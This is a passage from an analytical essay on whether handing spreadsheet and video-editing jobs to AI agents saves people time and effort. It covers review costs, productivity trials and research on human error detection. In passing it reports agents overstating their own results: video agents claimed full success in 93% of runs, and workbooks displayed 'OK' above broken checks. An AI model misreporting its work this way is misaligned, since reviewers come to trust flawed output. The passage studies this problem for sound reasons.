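In the researchers' main scenario, a person reviews the model's result, tries again if it isn't good enough, and does the whole job by hand if no attempt succeeds. With only one try before the person takes over, the formula is:

expected time = model's time + review + (1 − win rate) × doing the job

The win rate is the share of attempts that graders rated better than the expert's. The model took only minutes, so the break-even win rate is roughly the review time divided by the time the expert needs to do the job. Dividing 109 minutes by 404 gives about 27%, close to the 28% in the workbook example. The results fall on both sides of break-even. A speed ratio below 1 means that the person would have been faster without the model.

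| Model | Win rate | Speed-up if the model's time were all that counted | Speed-up with one try, then by hand | Speed-up with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Once review and redoing are counted, GPT-5's ninety-fold speed-up falls to 12%, which saves about 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours. Retrying after a failure has the same break-even success rate as trying once, 27%, because each attempt has the same chance of success and takes the same time to review. Retrying saves more time than a single attempt when the success rate is above 27% and loses more when it is below. A person who kept asking GPT-4o until it succeeded would have taken more than twice as long as one who did the job without it.

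These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones win more often. But the break-even point and the maximum time saved hardly depend on the model. Even an agent that always succeeded would save at most 295 of the 404 minutes if someone still spent 109 minutes reviewing its work.

Some of the model's assumptions make delegation look worse than it is. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that every failure means redoing the whole job, but when experts looked again at the GPT-5 products that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". They called about 29% bad or catastrophic. If fixing a failure took half as long as doing the job, GPT-5 would save about 167 minutes instead of 44. The researchers also note that reviewers would probably get faster and that a second attempt would benefit from a better prompt.

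Other assumptions in the model make delegating to the agent look better. It doesn't count the time spent writing instructions, because the tasks came with full instructions already written. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. A person who saves time by writing a shorter brief may therefore spend more time fixing the output. The model also leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which made up roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures.

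Both times could also be too high or too low. The experts may have over- or underestimated how long their own jobs took. The graders had a human expert's version to compare with the model's, which an analyst reviewing an agent's workbook does not have. Reading two products takes longer than reading one, but a good version makes the faults in a bad one much easier to see.

### When the failures are the long jobs

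Agents fail more often on long jobs than on short ones, but OpenAI's estimate multiplies the average failure rate by the average length of a job, which assumes that they fail equally often on both. In GDPval, models won most often on tasks of up to two hours and less often as tasks got longer. The top agents in MBABench-2.0 likewise solved most of the easy tasks and failed most of the hard ones. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance work, makes the general point that a success rate on routine cases doesn't show whether the remaining cases take more effort than average.

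An agent's average success rate can overstate the time it saves if it fails on the longest jobs. Suppose an analyst has five workbooks to build in a week. Four would take her four hours each and the fifth 29, which makes 45 hours, or nine on average. The agent succeeds on the four short ones, a success rate of 80%. She spends 2.5 hours on briefing and review for each workbook and rebuilds any that fail. Using the averages, she would expect to spend 21.5 hours, less than half the original total. But the workbook she has to rebuild is the 29-hour one, so she spends 41.5 hours and saves only 3.5.

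The worker would do better to keep the long job or hand over only parts of it. To do that, she has to know beforehand which jobs the agent will fail, and she can't learn that from a single success rate.

### Why a workbook is slow to check

A spreadsheet cell shows its result and hides the formula behind it, so a profit margin looks the same whether it comes from a live calculation, a typed number or a formula pointing to the wrong row. To tell them apart, the reviewer has to look inside the cell.

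In a well-built model she doesn't have to look inside every cell. If a single formula runs across all 3,653 days of a forecast, she can read it once and then confirm that the rest of the row copies it. Her effort depends more on the number of different formulas than on the number of cells. This is why the agents' habits described earlier, such as packing several calculations into one long formula, slow her down even when the answer is right. Poeltl and colleagues also found that the Excel add-ins often left out names for key inputs, sources for assumptions and notes explaining the formulas. If nothing shows where a growth rate of 4% came from, she has to find out. They found too that GPT-6 Astra in Codex filled even small models with thousands of inactive rows or columns of formulas.

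The researchers had the same problem when they tested their AI judge against human experts. They had the experts grade only 12 of the roughly 2,000 workbooks the agents had produced, because grading by hand took so long. Those experts had the correct solution and a list of what to look for, and an analyst at work usually has neither.

Omissions, like the three missing tenancies, take even more effort to catch, because the reviewer has to search the source again. Suppose gathering the figures takes three of the nine hours in the worked example. If the analyst repeats that search in full, review takes five hours instead of two, and the total rises to about eight, which saves only about one hour.

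She can save effort by picking entries at random from the source files and checking whether they appear in the workbook. If the agent missed one entry in ten, ten picks have a 65% chance of exposing at least one gap, and thirty picks have a 96% chance. The sample must come from the source files because the workbook contains only what the agent found. Sampling can reveal careless gathering, but it will probably miss the single lease with an unusual break clause.

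### Why a one-minute video can take hours to check

Unlike a spreadsheet, a finished video has no formulas to check. An editor can watch a sixty-second commercial in a minute and will probably notice a slow opening or a clumsy caption on the first viewing, but she can't see the footage the agent left out.

For the brand commercial in Timeline-Bench, that footage runs to about four hours, 240 times the length of the cut. Suppose, for illustration, that the editor would need 14 hours to make the commercial by hand. With an agent, she spends half an hour on the brief, half an hour watching and annotating the cut, and six hours repairing it if it falls short. At the best agent's success rate of 27%, her time averages about 5.4 hours. If she also views all the footage to see the takes missing from the cut, the average rises to 9.4 hours. She still saves time, but viewing the footage takes almost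 as long as the repairs do on average.

For an interview, a video editor can shorten her review by skimming the transcript for a better line, although it won't show whether the speaker looked bored. If the cut needs repair, viewing the footage is still useful because she has to know what else is available before she can replace a shot.

The brand commercial is the extreme case. Gupta and colleagues' Timeline-Bench covers 56 assignments of very different kinds, with a median of only 12.4 minutes of source footage, and 30 of them required choosing between takes. A travel commercial came with less than 15 seconds of camera footage and 603 photographs, which an editor could scan quickly. On such jobs, an editor can look at everything. The effort of reviewing a video edit therefore depends mostly on how much material the cut came from.

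Reviewing a video takes less time than reviewing a workbook, but it is also a weaker test, because it ends in an opinion, while a workbook review can at least settle whether the arithmetic is right. The editors in Timeline-Bench often disagreed about the same video, even though they had a professional's version to compare it with. An editor at work has to imagine the better version.

### Who pays for checking

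Economists have begun to treat checking as a scarce resource. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that as AI makes producing work cheap, people's limited capacity to verify it will hold back growth. They give the cost of verifying a task as

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn how a piece of work turned out. It can be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a venture capital investment. A longer delay increases the burden on the person who approved the work, because they remain responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experience reduces this burden, since an expert can often foresee how something will turn out.

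An employer's verification budget is the most it will pay to have a task checked. If an agent can do the task cheaply but checking costs more than that budget, the employer has a reason to use the work unchecked. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Runaway Risk Zone". Suppose two hours of an analyst's review cost $200. If the employer expects to bear only $150 of the losses that review would prevent, it saves money by skipping the review, even if clients would lose thousands. The analyst then works fewer hours, though her name may still be on the unchecked workbook.

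The theory fits some parts of a spreadsheet job better than others. The growth rate in a ten-year forecast takes years to prove right or wrong, but an analyst can find the weekday error in DayMonthYear in a minute by adding up one week and getting $500 instead of $700. For mistakes of this kind, review time depends on how the workbook is laid out and how much source material lies behind it. The formula leaves out both, as well as the four hours of footage. It is more useful for explaining why a firm might decline to pay for review than for predicting how long a review will take.

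It also measures money, which can move in the opposite direction from effort. Catalini and colleagues consider a case where experts' wages rise faster than their experience. If doubling an expert's experience halves her checking time but multiplies her wage by 2.8, each review costs her employer about 40% more.

They acknowledge that some tasks, such as finding a mathematical proof, are much easier to check than to do. Parts of both trades are like this. It takes a second to check that a workbook balances or that a commercial lasts sixty seconds. But each check covers only one property of the product, and a workbook can balance on every day and still be wrong.

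### When the steps of a job depend on one another

A workbook or a cut is a sequence of linked steps, so it matters where the person stops to check. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that can hand a run of neighbouring steps to AI and have a worker check only the last one. They call such a run a chain. The AI attempts the whole chain until it succeeds, and the worker's expected time is

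time for one brief and check ÷ (the steps' success rates multiplied together)

One of their examples has three steps that take a person 25, 6 and 8 units of time. The AI succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. Taken one by one, the cheapest arrangement leaves the first two to the person and costs 35.4 units. Giving the AI all three, with one brief and check costing 4 units, brings this down to

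4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) ≈ 15.6

It can make sense to give the AI a step that it fails 70% of the time, because doing that step by hand would mean an extra handover. The same reasoning favours one long handover over several short ones. Two adjacent steps that aren't worth delegating separately can be worth delegating together, because they share a check. Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in data on AI use, where the steps people gave to AI were next to each other far more often than expected by chance.

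The result depends heavily on the assumption that checking a long chain takes no more time than checking its last step. The economists acknowledge that checking could take longer as the chain grows, but leave this out for simplicity. In their example, a brief and check take 4 units, and the chain stops beating the step-by-step arrangement once they take more than about 9. If the worker had to check all three steps, each round would take 32.5 units and the chain about 127, by their figures. The assumption seems wrong for a financial workbook. The weekday error happens early and leaves a plausible valuation at the end, so the analyst has to look at the middle of the chain to find it. For a video, the assumption is more reasonable when the fault is slow pacing, which an editor can see in the finished cut, than when the agent picked the wrong take.

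The model also assumes that failures are independent, so that an agent given enough attempts will eventually succeed. But seven agents made the same mistake about share capital in DayMonthYear. An agent that misreads an instruction once may misread it again, and then the worker has to rewrite the brief or repair the workbook herself. Even when an attempt succeeds, she can stop there only if she recognises that it has.

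Doing a step can also make a person better at the next one. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, shows that automating the first few steps of such a job may add little or nothing to output, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. This plausibly applies to review. An analyst who typed in the figures remembers that one year's revenue included a one-off sale, and an editor who logged the footage knows that the third take was better. If an agent does those steps, the analyst and the editor have to learn this during review or go without it.

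Gans and Goldfarb (2026) are more optimistic in *O-Ring Automation*. They model jobs in which the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step spoils the whole, as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A worker divides a fixed amount of time among the steps, so when a machine takes one over, she can spend longer on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

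Suppose a nine-hour job has three equal steps, the quality of each step equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. By hand, the analyst's output is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If an agent does one step equally well, she can spend 4.5 hours on each of the other two, and output rises to 3 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 61. This calculation assumes that an automated step no longer takes any of the worker's time, an assumption aleximas states in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*

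Reviewing the agent's work removes most of the gain. If she spends 2.5 hours briefing the agent and checking its step, she has 3.25 hours for each of the other steps, and output is about 32. If the agent's quality is also a little lower than hers, at 2.5 instead of 3, output falls to about 26, less than she produced alone. So the focus mechanism needs steps that are quick to check. Formatting a summary page probably qualifies, but building the daily balance sheet does not.

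Even when the mechanism works, the analyst in this example still works nine hours. The model assumes her hours are fixed, so all the time the agent saves goes into doing the remaining steps better. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans describes a lawyer who is freed from document review and spends more care on strategy, and he cautions that higher productivity doesn't automatically mean shorter hours. The client gets a better workbook, and the three hours the analyst used to spend building go to more checking and judgment.

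## Do people feel and show less effort when an agent does most of the steps?

When people do a single task with AI, they usually say it takes less mental effort than doing it alone. The savings in time are smaller and less certain than the savings in effort, and people tend to overestimate both. Most of this evidence comes from chatbots, coding assistants and tools that help with one step. There appears to be no published trial in which professionals did comparable spreadsheet or video-editing jobs both with and without an agent and rated the workload of each. The calculations above depend on how much more taxing an hour with an agent is than an hour of building, and nobody seems to know that figure.

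Studies of spreadsheet agents tend to compare one agent with another. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) compared people's use of two versions of an AI tool in Excel, and *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) compared two agent interfaces.

Researchers know how to run the missing comparison, because they ran it on earlier video tools. For *Videogenic* (2022), 12 professional editors made one highlight video with a tool that finds the best moments and another by hand in Premiere Pro. They timed themselves and filled in the NASA-TLX after each video. The whole session took about 40 minutes. *Soundify* (2021) collected ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration from 12 editors matching sound effects to video. Each tool automated only one step. A trial of agents would need longer sessions, since a workbook can take nine hours.

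### Spreadsheets and data analysis

The closest comparison in spreadsheet work comes from clinical trials. Trial staff have to go through a protocol that can be more than 100 pages long and record details such as who may take part and which tests happen at each visit. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, had 13 trial coordinators do a simulated version of this work and compared correcting a sheet that an AI system had filled in with starting from an empty one. Correcting the AI's sheet was at least 40% faster, and the coordinators rated it less cognitively demanding and strongly preferred it.

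A 40% cut in time reduces total effort unless each remaining hour becomes about 1.7 times as hard. The coordinators found the work easier as well as shorter, so their total effort almost certainly fell. But the three researchers work for Banting Health AI, which built the system, and the sample was only 13 people.

The task was also unusually easy to check, because the coordinators were copying facts out of a document and the system pointed to the source passage for each entry. In a separate test on 23 protocols, the system got 87.8% of the information right, so about one item in eight would have needed correcting. Someone checking the logic of a ten-year forecast has no source passage to compare it with.

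Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) studied that kind of checking in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* They watched 22 professionals review analyses by an AI assistant, most of which contained an error. Half of the participants did their own analysis mainly in spreadsheets. In one task, the assistant was asked how many items bought in November had been returned, and it counted units instead of distinct products. The participants could see the assistant's explanation, its code and the data at each stage, and they thought aloud as they decided whether the answer was right.

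Participants often began by working out what the AI had done. Once something looked wrong, they checked whether the data made sense. Most needed to see both the AI's steps and the data, for example reading a step and then opening a table to see its effect. One participant checking an analysis of flights spotted a problem from the written explanation alone and only then looked at the data.

A reviewer has to work out what steps were taken and what the data contain, which an analyst who does the work herself already knows. This may make an hour of review harder than an hour of building, but Gu and colleagues' study can't confirm it because they had no group working without AI and collected no workload ratings.

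Their study does suggest that the effort of reviewing varies. A reviewer who notices nothing odd in the explanation may hardly look at the data, so her review will be short and easy. If she does notice something, she has a second, slower task. The study also left out some of the effort of real delegation, because participants didn't write the prompt and couldn't ask follow-up questions.

### Video editing

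For video, the best recent evidence concerns fine adjustments to a sequence that has already been assembled. After putting the clips in order, an editor moves cuts by a few frames, for example so that the viewer sees a listener's face just before the speaker finishes. In *Micro-Edits*, Tran, Shin and colleagues (2026) built tools that mark promising places for each cut, such as frames where a gesture carries over from one shot to the next. A later version added a browser for finding shots of characters reacting.

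Six professional editors tried the first version and ten editors tried the second. Each of them edited a one-minute dialogue scene by hand and another with the tools. Tran and colleagues logged every action in the second study and had usable records for nine editors:

| Average per editor | By hand | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Editing operations | 50.7 | 18.8 |
| Operations per minute | 4.9 | 1.4 |
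| Length of session | 11.4 minutes | 13.1 minutes |

The editors did much less handwork with the tools, but five of the nine took longer and four were quicker. One went from 6 minutes to 17, and another from 7.4 to 4.6. On average, the editors spent 3.6 minutes of each assisted session browsing reaction shots, which they weren't told to add when they worked by hand. Tran and colleagues conclude that the editors used the effort they saved to try more alternatives. One editor said that when time is short you take the first thing that works, but that with the tools "the cost of trying is a lot lower".

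The editors still gave the tools a median of 7 out of 7 for efficiency. They may have been rating ease, or how much they got done, more than speed. One said having markers to choose from "helped prevent decision fatigue", because she chose from about three options instead of a long run of frames.

The tools helped with one step, which is quite different from delegation. They suggested changes to a rough cut, and the editors made the decisions. The markers showed the editors alternatives that an agent delivering a finished cut would leave in the raw footage.

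Tran and colleagues, some of whom work at Adobe, didn't use the NASA-TLX, and counting operations measures physical effort better than mental effort. Seven of the nine editors would apply a suggestion, preview it, undo it and try another before settling on one. Each round takes only a few clicks but requires a judgment, so editors could be making more decisions per minute while performing fewer operations.

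Workload scores are available for image editing, a related trade. *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) compared work with and without AI assistance among six intermediate users and six professionals. With AI, the intermediates' average mental demand fell from 4.50 to 2.50, and their overall workload score fell from 3.17 to 2.36. The professionals' mental demand rose from 2.33 to 2.83, while their overall score barely changed, from 2.47 to 2.44. With six people in each group, the professionals' half-point rise could easily be chance. They had found the task fairly easy without AI, so the tool had less effort to remove.

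### Software development

The best measurements come from software development, where researchers have run randomised trials on real work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, averaging about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task.

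The developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when AI was allowed. Before they started, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts whom the researchers asked to predict the result were further off, expecting cuts of 39% and 38%.

A job that takes 19% longer still takes less total effort if each hour is at least 16% less demanding. Becker and colleagues considered this explanation, which they call "trading speed for ease", and found mixed evidence. One developer said that tasks with AI felt like less effort, and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. A third noticed no difference in effort. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using the AI code editor, so they were getting some benefit from it. But nobody rated the workload of each task, which would have settled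 the question.

Those tools are now nearly two years old, and METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer ones, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The new trial covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks between August 2025 and early 2026. Ten developers from the first trial were an estimated 18% faster with AI (plausible range 38% faster to 9% slower), and the 47 new recruits were an estimated 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both ranges include the possibility that AI made no difference to speed.

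METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 by hand, which are the tasks where delegation would save the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So the developers had some sense of where AI would help, even if they were poor at estimating how much.

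The refusals are also evidence about effort. One developer said "my head's going to explode" if he did too much the old way, and compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Work without AI had become harder for him than it used to be. Comparing how such people work with and without AI would show a large saving in effort, but part of it would come from the unaided work feeling worse.

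Some developers also struggled to report how long they had spent on each task, because they worked on something unrelated while the agent was running. A trial with analysts would have the same problem.

### Why the felt saving is larger than the measured one

The developers' estimates in the first METR trial were off by 39 percentage points, even after they had done the work. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested where such misjudgments come from. Their three experiments, with 2,691 people, used tasks that anyone can finish in under five minutes, such as arithmetic and summarising. In the most relevant experiment, one group predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take with and without AI. Other people were randomly assigned to do the tasks with or without a chatbot, and rated their effort on a 7-point version of the NASA-TLX.

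| | Predicted without AI | Actual without AI | Predicted with AI | Actual with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time (seconds) | 99.0 | 93.7 | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Effort rating | 2.66 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 1.74 |

The chatbot saved people 7.5 seconds, which was too small to distinguish from zero, compared with a predicted 55.7. It made the tasks feel easier by 0.62 points, though people had predicted 0.90. Some of METR's developers described the same pattern of less effort without much time saved.

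People misjudged time and effort for different reasons. They were right about how long the tasks would take them alone, but thought the AI version would take half as long as it did. They seem to have overlooked the time spent writing the prompt, which averaged 48.7 seconds, and reading the reply, which averaged 37.6. They judged the effort of the AI version almost perfectly, but thought doing the tasks themselves would be harder than it was.

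The second error is a problem for any survey that asks workers whether AI has made a job easier. A worker who always uses AI for a job has to compare it with doing the job unaided, which she only imagines or half remembers. If she imagines that as harder than it would be, she will overstate the saving, even if she describes her work with AI accurately. Using AI may not correct this. In a study by Yu and colleagues, people first assigned to use AI chose it again for 44.5% of later simple tasks, while people who had first worked alone chose it for 27.7%. The first group was also more inclined to believe that AI was faster.

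Self-reported gains in speed are larger still. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual productivity, reported the smallest increase in the value of their work of any group. The survey and the trials covered different people and somewhat different tools, so the gap between a threefold gain and one of 4% to 18% isn't all exaggeration. But the survey answers can show at most whether people got faster, not by how much.

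Effort, unlike speed, can't be checked against a clock. Even the "actual" effort in Yu and colleagues' table is a rating, although people gave it just after doing the task. If an editor says a job left her less tired, that is evidence about her burden even if she is wrong about how long it took. Her report becomes unreliable when she has to compare the job with one she didn't do.

### Which parts of the work shrink and which grow

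Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people in many occupations who used generative AI at work at least once a week, nearly all of them through ChatGPT. The respondents described 936 real tasks and said, for each one, whether AI had changed how much effort each of six kinds of thinking took. The table gives the share of answers, leaving out cases where the respondent thought that kind of thinking didn't apply.

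| Type of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling and finding information | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Understanding and organising it | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying it to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Evaluating and checking quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Lee and colleagues use respondents' written explanations to describe a shift from gathering information to verifying it, from solving problems to fitting the AI's answer into the work, and from doing a task to overseeing it. For example, 111 people wrote that finding information had become easier, and 56 wrote that they now spent more effort verifying it.

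In the ratings, AI relieved checking less than any other activity, and checking was about three times as likely as any other to have become harder. But even checking took less effort in more than half of the cases. When effort falls a lot for other kinds of thinking and only a little for checking, checking becomes a larger share of the remaining effort. A worker can then feel that she does nothing but check, even though she spends less effort on checking than before.

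These were mostly short exchanges with a chatbot, in which a person could read the whole answer. Asking for a paragraph leads to a very different amount of checking than asking for a 3,653-day forecast. The respondents were also regular users, so people who had tried AI and found it not worth the trouble were less likely to be in the sample.

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of developers at work and found that those who could use AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information. The video editors performed fewer than half as many operations with AI. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 87 people said AI saved them effort by putting information into a readable format.

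Specifying the task is one part of the work that grows when an agent does most of the steps. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, writing the prompt took longer than reading the answer, even though participants copied 41% of the prompts straight from the instructions. One of Lee and colleagues' respondents wrote that image generation "requires more effort for everything except the actual image generation". He had to decide what he wanted, work out how to phrase it for the AI, and correct the result. A financial analyst's brief is harder to write than these prompts because she has to spell out all her preferences.

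When the developers could use AI, they spent about 4% of their time waiting and were idle a little more than when they couldn't. With the agents of 2025 and 2026, the wait is often long enough to start another job, so workers switch between tasks instead of waiting. None of these studies measured the effort of switching. A workload questionnaire about a single task misses it, because the effort of getting back into a task falls between two tasks.

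Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took the developers only about 9% of their time, but they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 75% of them said they read every line of its code. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he threw away the changes and did it by hand.

How much effort people put into evaluating an AI's output also depends on how much they trust the AI. Lee and colleagues coded the answers from −2 for "much less effort" to +2 for "much more". For each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a scale from 1 to 5, reported effort fell by 0.23, a difference of nearly one point between the least and most confident respondents. People who were more confident in their own ability reported slightly more effort, at 0.10 per point.

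The survey can't show whether confident users save effort because the AI does well on their tasks or because they check less. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that people who reported less effort could have had their thinking supported by AI or could have done less thinking. Respondents said they had done no critical thinking in about 40% of the tasks. Many of those tasks were trivial, and skipping the check on them was probably sensible, but skipping it on a valuation would be complacent.

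## How well do people catch an agent's mistakes?

People miss a large share of an agent's mistakes, even when they know they are looking for errors. A person checking a spreadsheet alone finds about 60% of the errors researchers have planted in it. In a small 2026 experiment with a web-search agent, people caught 39% to 65% of its wrong answers, depending on how the interface displayed its work. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for editors checking an agent's video.

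### What automation leaves to people

Psychologists described this problem long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and flight decks where computers had taken over routine control. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch the system and take over when it goes wrong.

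People are bad at monitoring automated systems, and automation also makes it harder for them to take over. An operator who no longer runs the plant by hand loses practice and is less aware of what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have time to do this.

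An analyst who opens an agent's workbook also lacks that feel, but she isn't handling an emergency and can develop it during the review.

Bainbridge also pointed out that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its work. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than a person can follow, the operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". The agents' workbooks described earlier hide the failure when a summary cell shows "OK" above a broken check.

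### Attention during a long check

Vigilance is the ability to pay attention to something for a long time. Bainbridge cites studies from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, a review, cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) describes the decline as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although researchers still disagree about its cause after more than 75 years.

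Watching is also tiring. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* cites an average NASA-TLX workload score of about 52 across 174 monitoring tasks, compared with about 42 for driving a car.

Reviewing a workbook is more varied than watching a display, and the analyst can take a break without missing anything. Her work is most like a vigilance task when she checks long runs of similar formulas, and a video editor's is when he reviews hours of raw footage. But the two-hour review in the earlier example is four times as long as Bainbridge's half hour. An analyst who checks the sheets in order will probably be least attentive when she reaches the valuation, which usually comes last.

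### Faults that are rare

People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even if the faults are just as visible. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

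*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports that trained radiologists and airport security screeners, like laboratory volunteers, are prone to the effect.

Researchers offer several explanations for why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift in criterion, in which people who rarely find anything start to need stronger evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed the misses mainly to mind wandering.

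The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including pairing up searchers and making them respond more slowly. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also led them to report more targets that weren't there.

Agents' mistakes aren't yet rare on demanding jobs. Most of the workbooks in MBABench-2.0 contained errors, so an analyst who expects them is usually right. The effect is more likely to matter on easy jobs that agents mostly get right, where she may check twenty sound files before reaching a faulty one. It may also matter within a single workbook, where one wrong formula can sit among hundreds of correct ones. Unlike the people in these experiments, though, she can check a number by recalculating it instead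 of relying on her eyes.

### Trust

Trust in a system can lead people to check it too little (complacency) or accept its output too readily (automation bias). *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of research on both, found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. People are normally in this situation when they start another job while an agent runs.

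They also concluded that practice alone doesn't cure complacency, and that attention is central to both problems. People under automation bias may look at evidence that contradicts the system without taking it in. Bainbridge gives the example of plants that made operators write down instrument readings so that they would pay attention, though people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If an employer adds a "reviewed by" box to a workbook, people may likewise fill it in without taking in the contents.

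Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that reviews other people's findings and presents no new data. They describe approval fatigue, in which users who must repeatedly approve an agent's next step stop paying attention to what they are approving. They also describe how people use poor shortcuts to judge an answer, such as fluent writing or the presence of citations. Software developers, for example, assume that code is correct because it passes its automated tests.

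People are also more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its decision before forming their own. An analyst who receives a finished workbook always sees the agent's growth rate before choosing one. The agent's closing message also encourages agreement, since the video agents claimed full success in 93% of runs.

### When the automation fails

Researchers pooled 18 experiments, most of them on simulated control tasks, that compared lower with higher degrees of automation. For each outcome they calculated a rank correlation, where +1 means that more automation always went with a higher score and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

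| Outcome | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance when it failed and people took over | −0.34 |
| Reported workload | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system was doing | −0.29 |

More automation helped people when it was working normally but left them worse off when it failed. Workload fell on average, but of the 12 experiments that measured it, it fell in only six, stayed the same in four and rose in two.

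The trade-off was sharpest when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. For that shift, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, although only two experiments measured it. An agent that delivers a finished workbook or video cut is well past that point.

In most of these experiments the participants were students. The failures were complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the task by hand, so the results describe how well people recover from a failure they know about. They don't measure how well an analyst would notice an agent's silent error.

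### Looking for planted errors in spreadsheets

To measure how well people catch spreadsheet errors, researchers typically plant a known number of errors in a workbook, ask people to find them and count how many they find. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, reports that in nine such experiments, with over 1,000 participants in total, people found an average of 60% of the errors.

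Detection rates vary widely around the average, depending on the error. One of the studies Panko cites tested experienced spreadsheet developers on 14 planted errors. No developer found all 14, and fewer than 60% caught even the simplest ones. Half of the errors had detection rates below 40%, and three had rates below 10%.

People are much better at building spreadsheets than at checking them. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people built about 96.1% of cells correctly. People are about 60% accurate at checking, which is the task left to an analyst when she delegates the building to an agent.

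Review may only bring an agent's work up to the standard of a spreadsheet that a person built and nobody checked. In SpreadsheetBench 2, the best model got 90% of the required cells in a financial model right. If a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong cells, which is the usual rate, roughly 4% of all the cells are still wrong, about the same share as when people build a spreadsheet alone. The match is partly coincidence, because the tasks differ and an agent's errors often share one cause.

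Panko collected 85 intensive inspections, most by professional auditors, of spreadsheets that organisations were using, and 94% of the spreadsheets contained errors. So when an analyst checks an agent's workbook imperfectly, the result should be compared with colleagues' own workbooks, which are often wrong too.

The 60% figure may be too optimistic for agents because their mistakes tend to be the kinds people find hardest to catch. Panko reports that people rarely catch omissions, especially when they have misunderstood the situation. The three missing tenancies described earlier were omissions. Errors of judgment are also hard to see. One agent in *MBABench-2.0* correctly subtracted two real figures, but the actual gross profit included other operating income and the budget figure did not.

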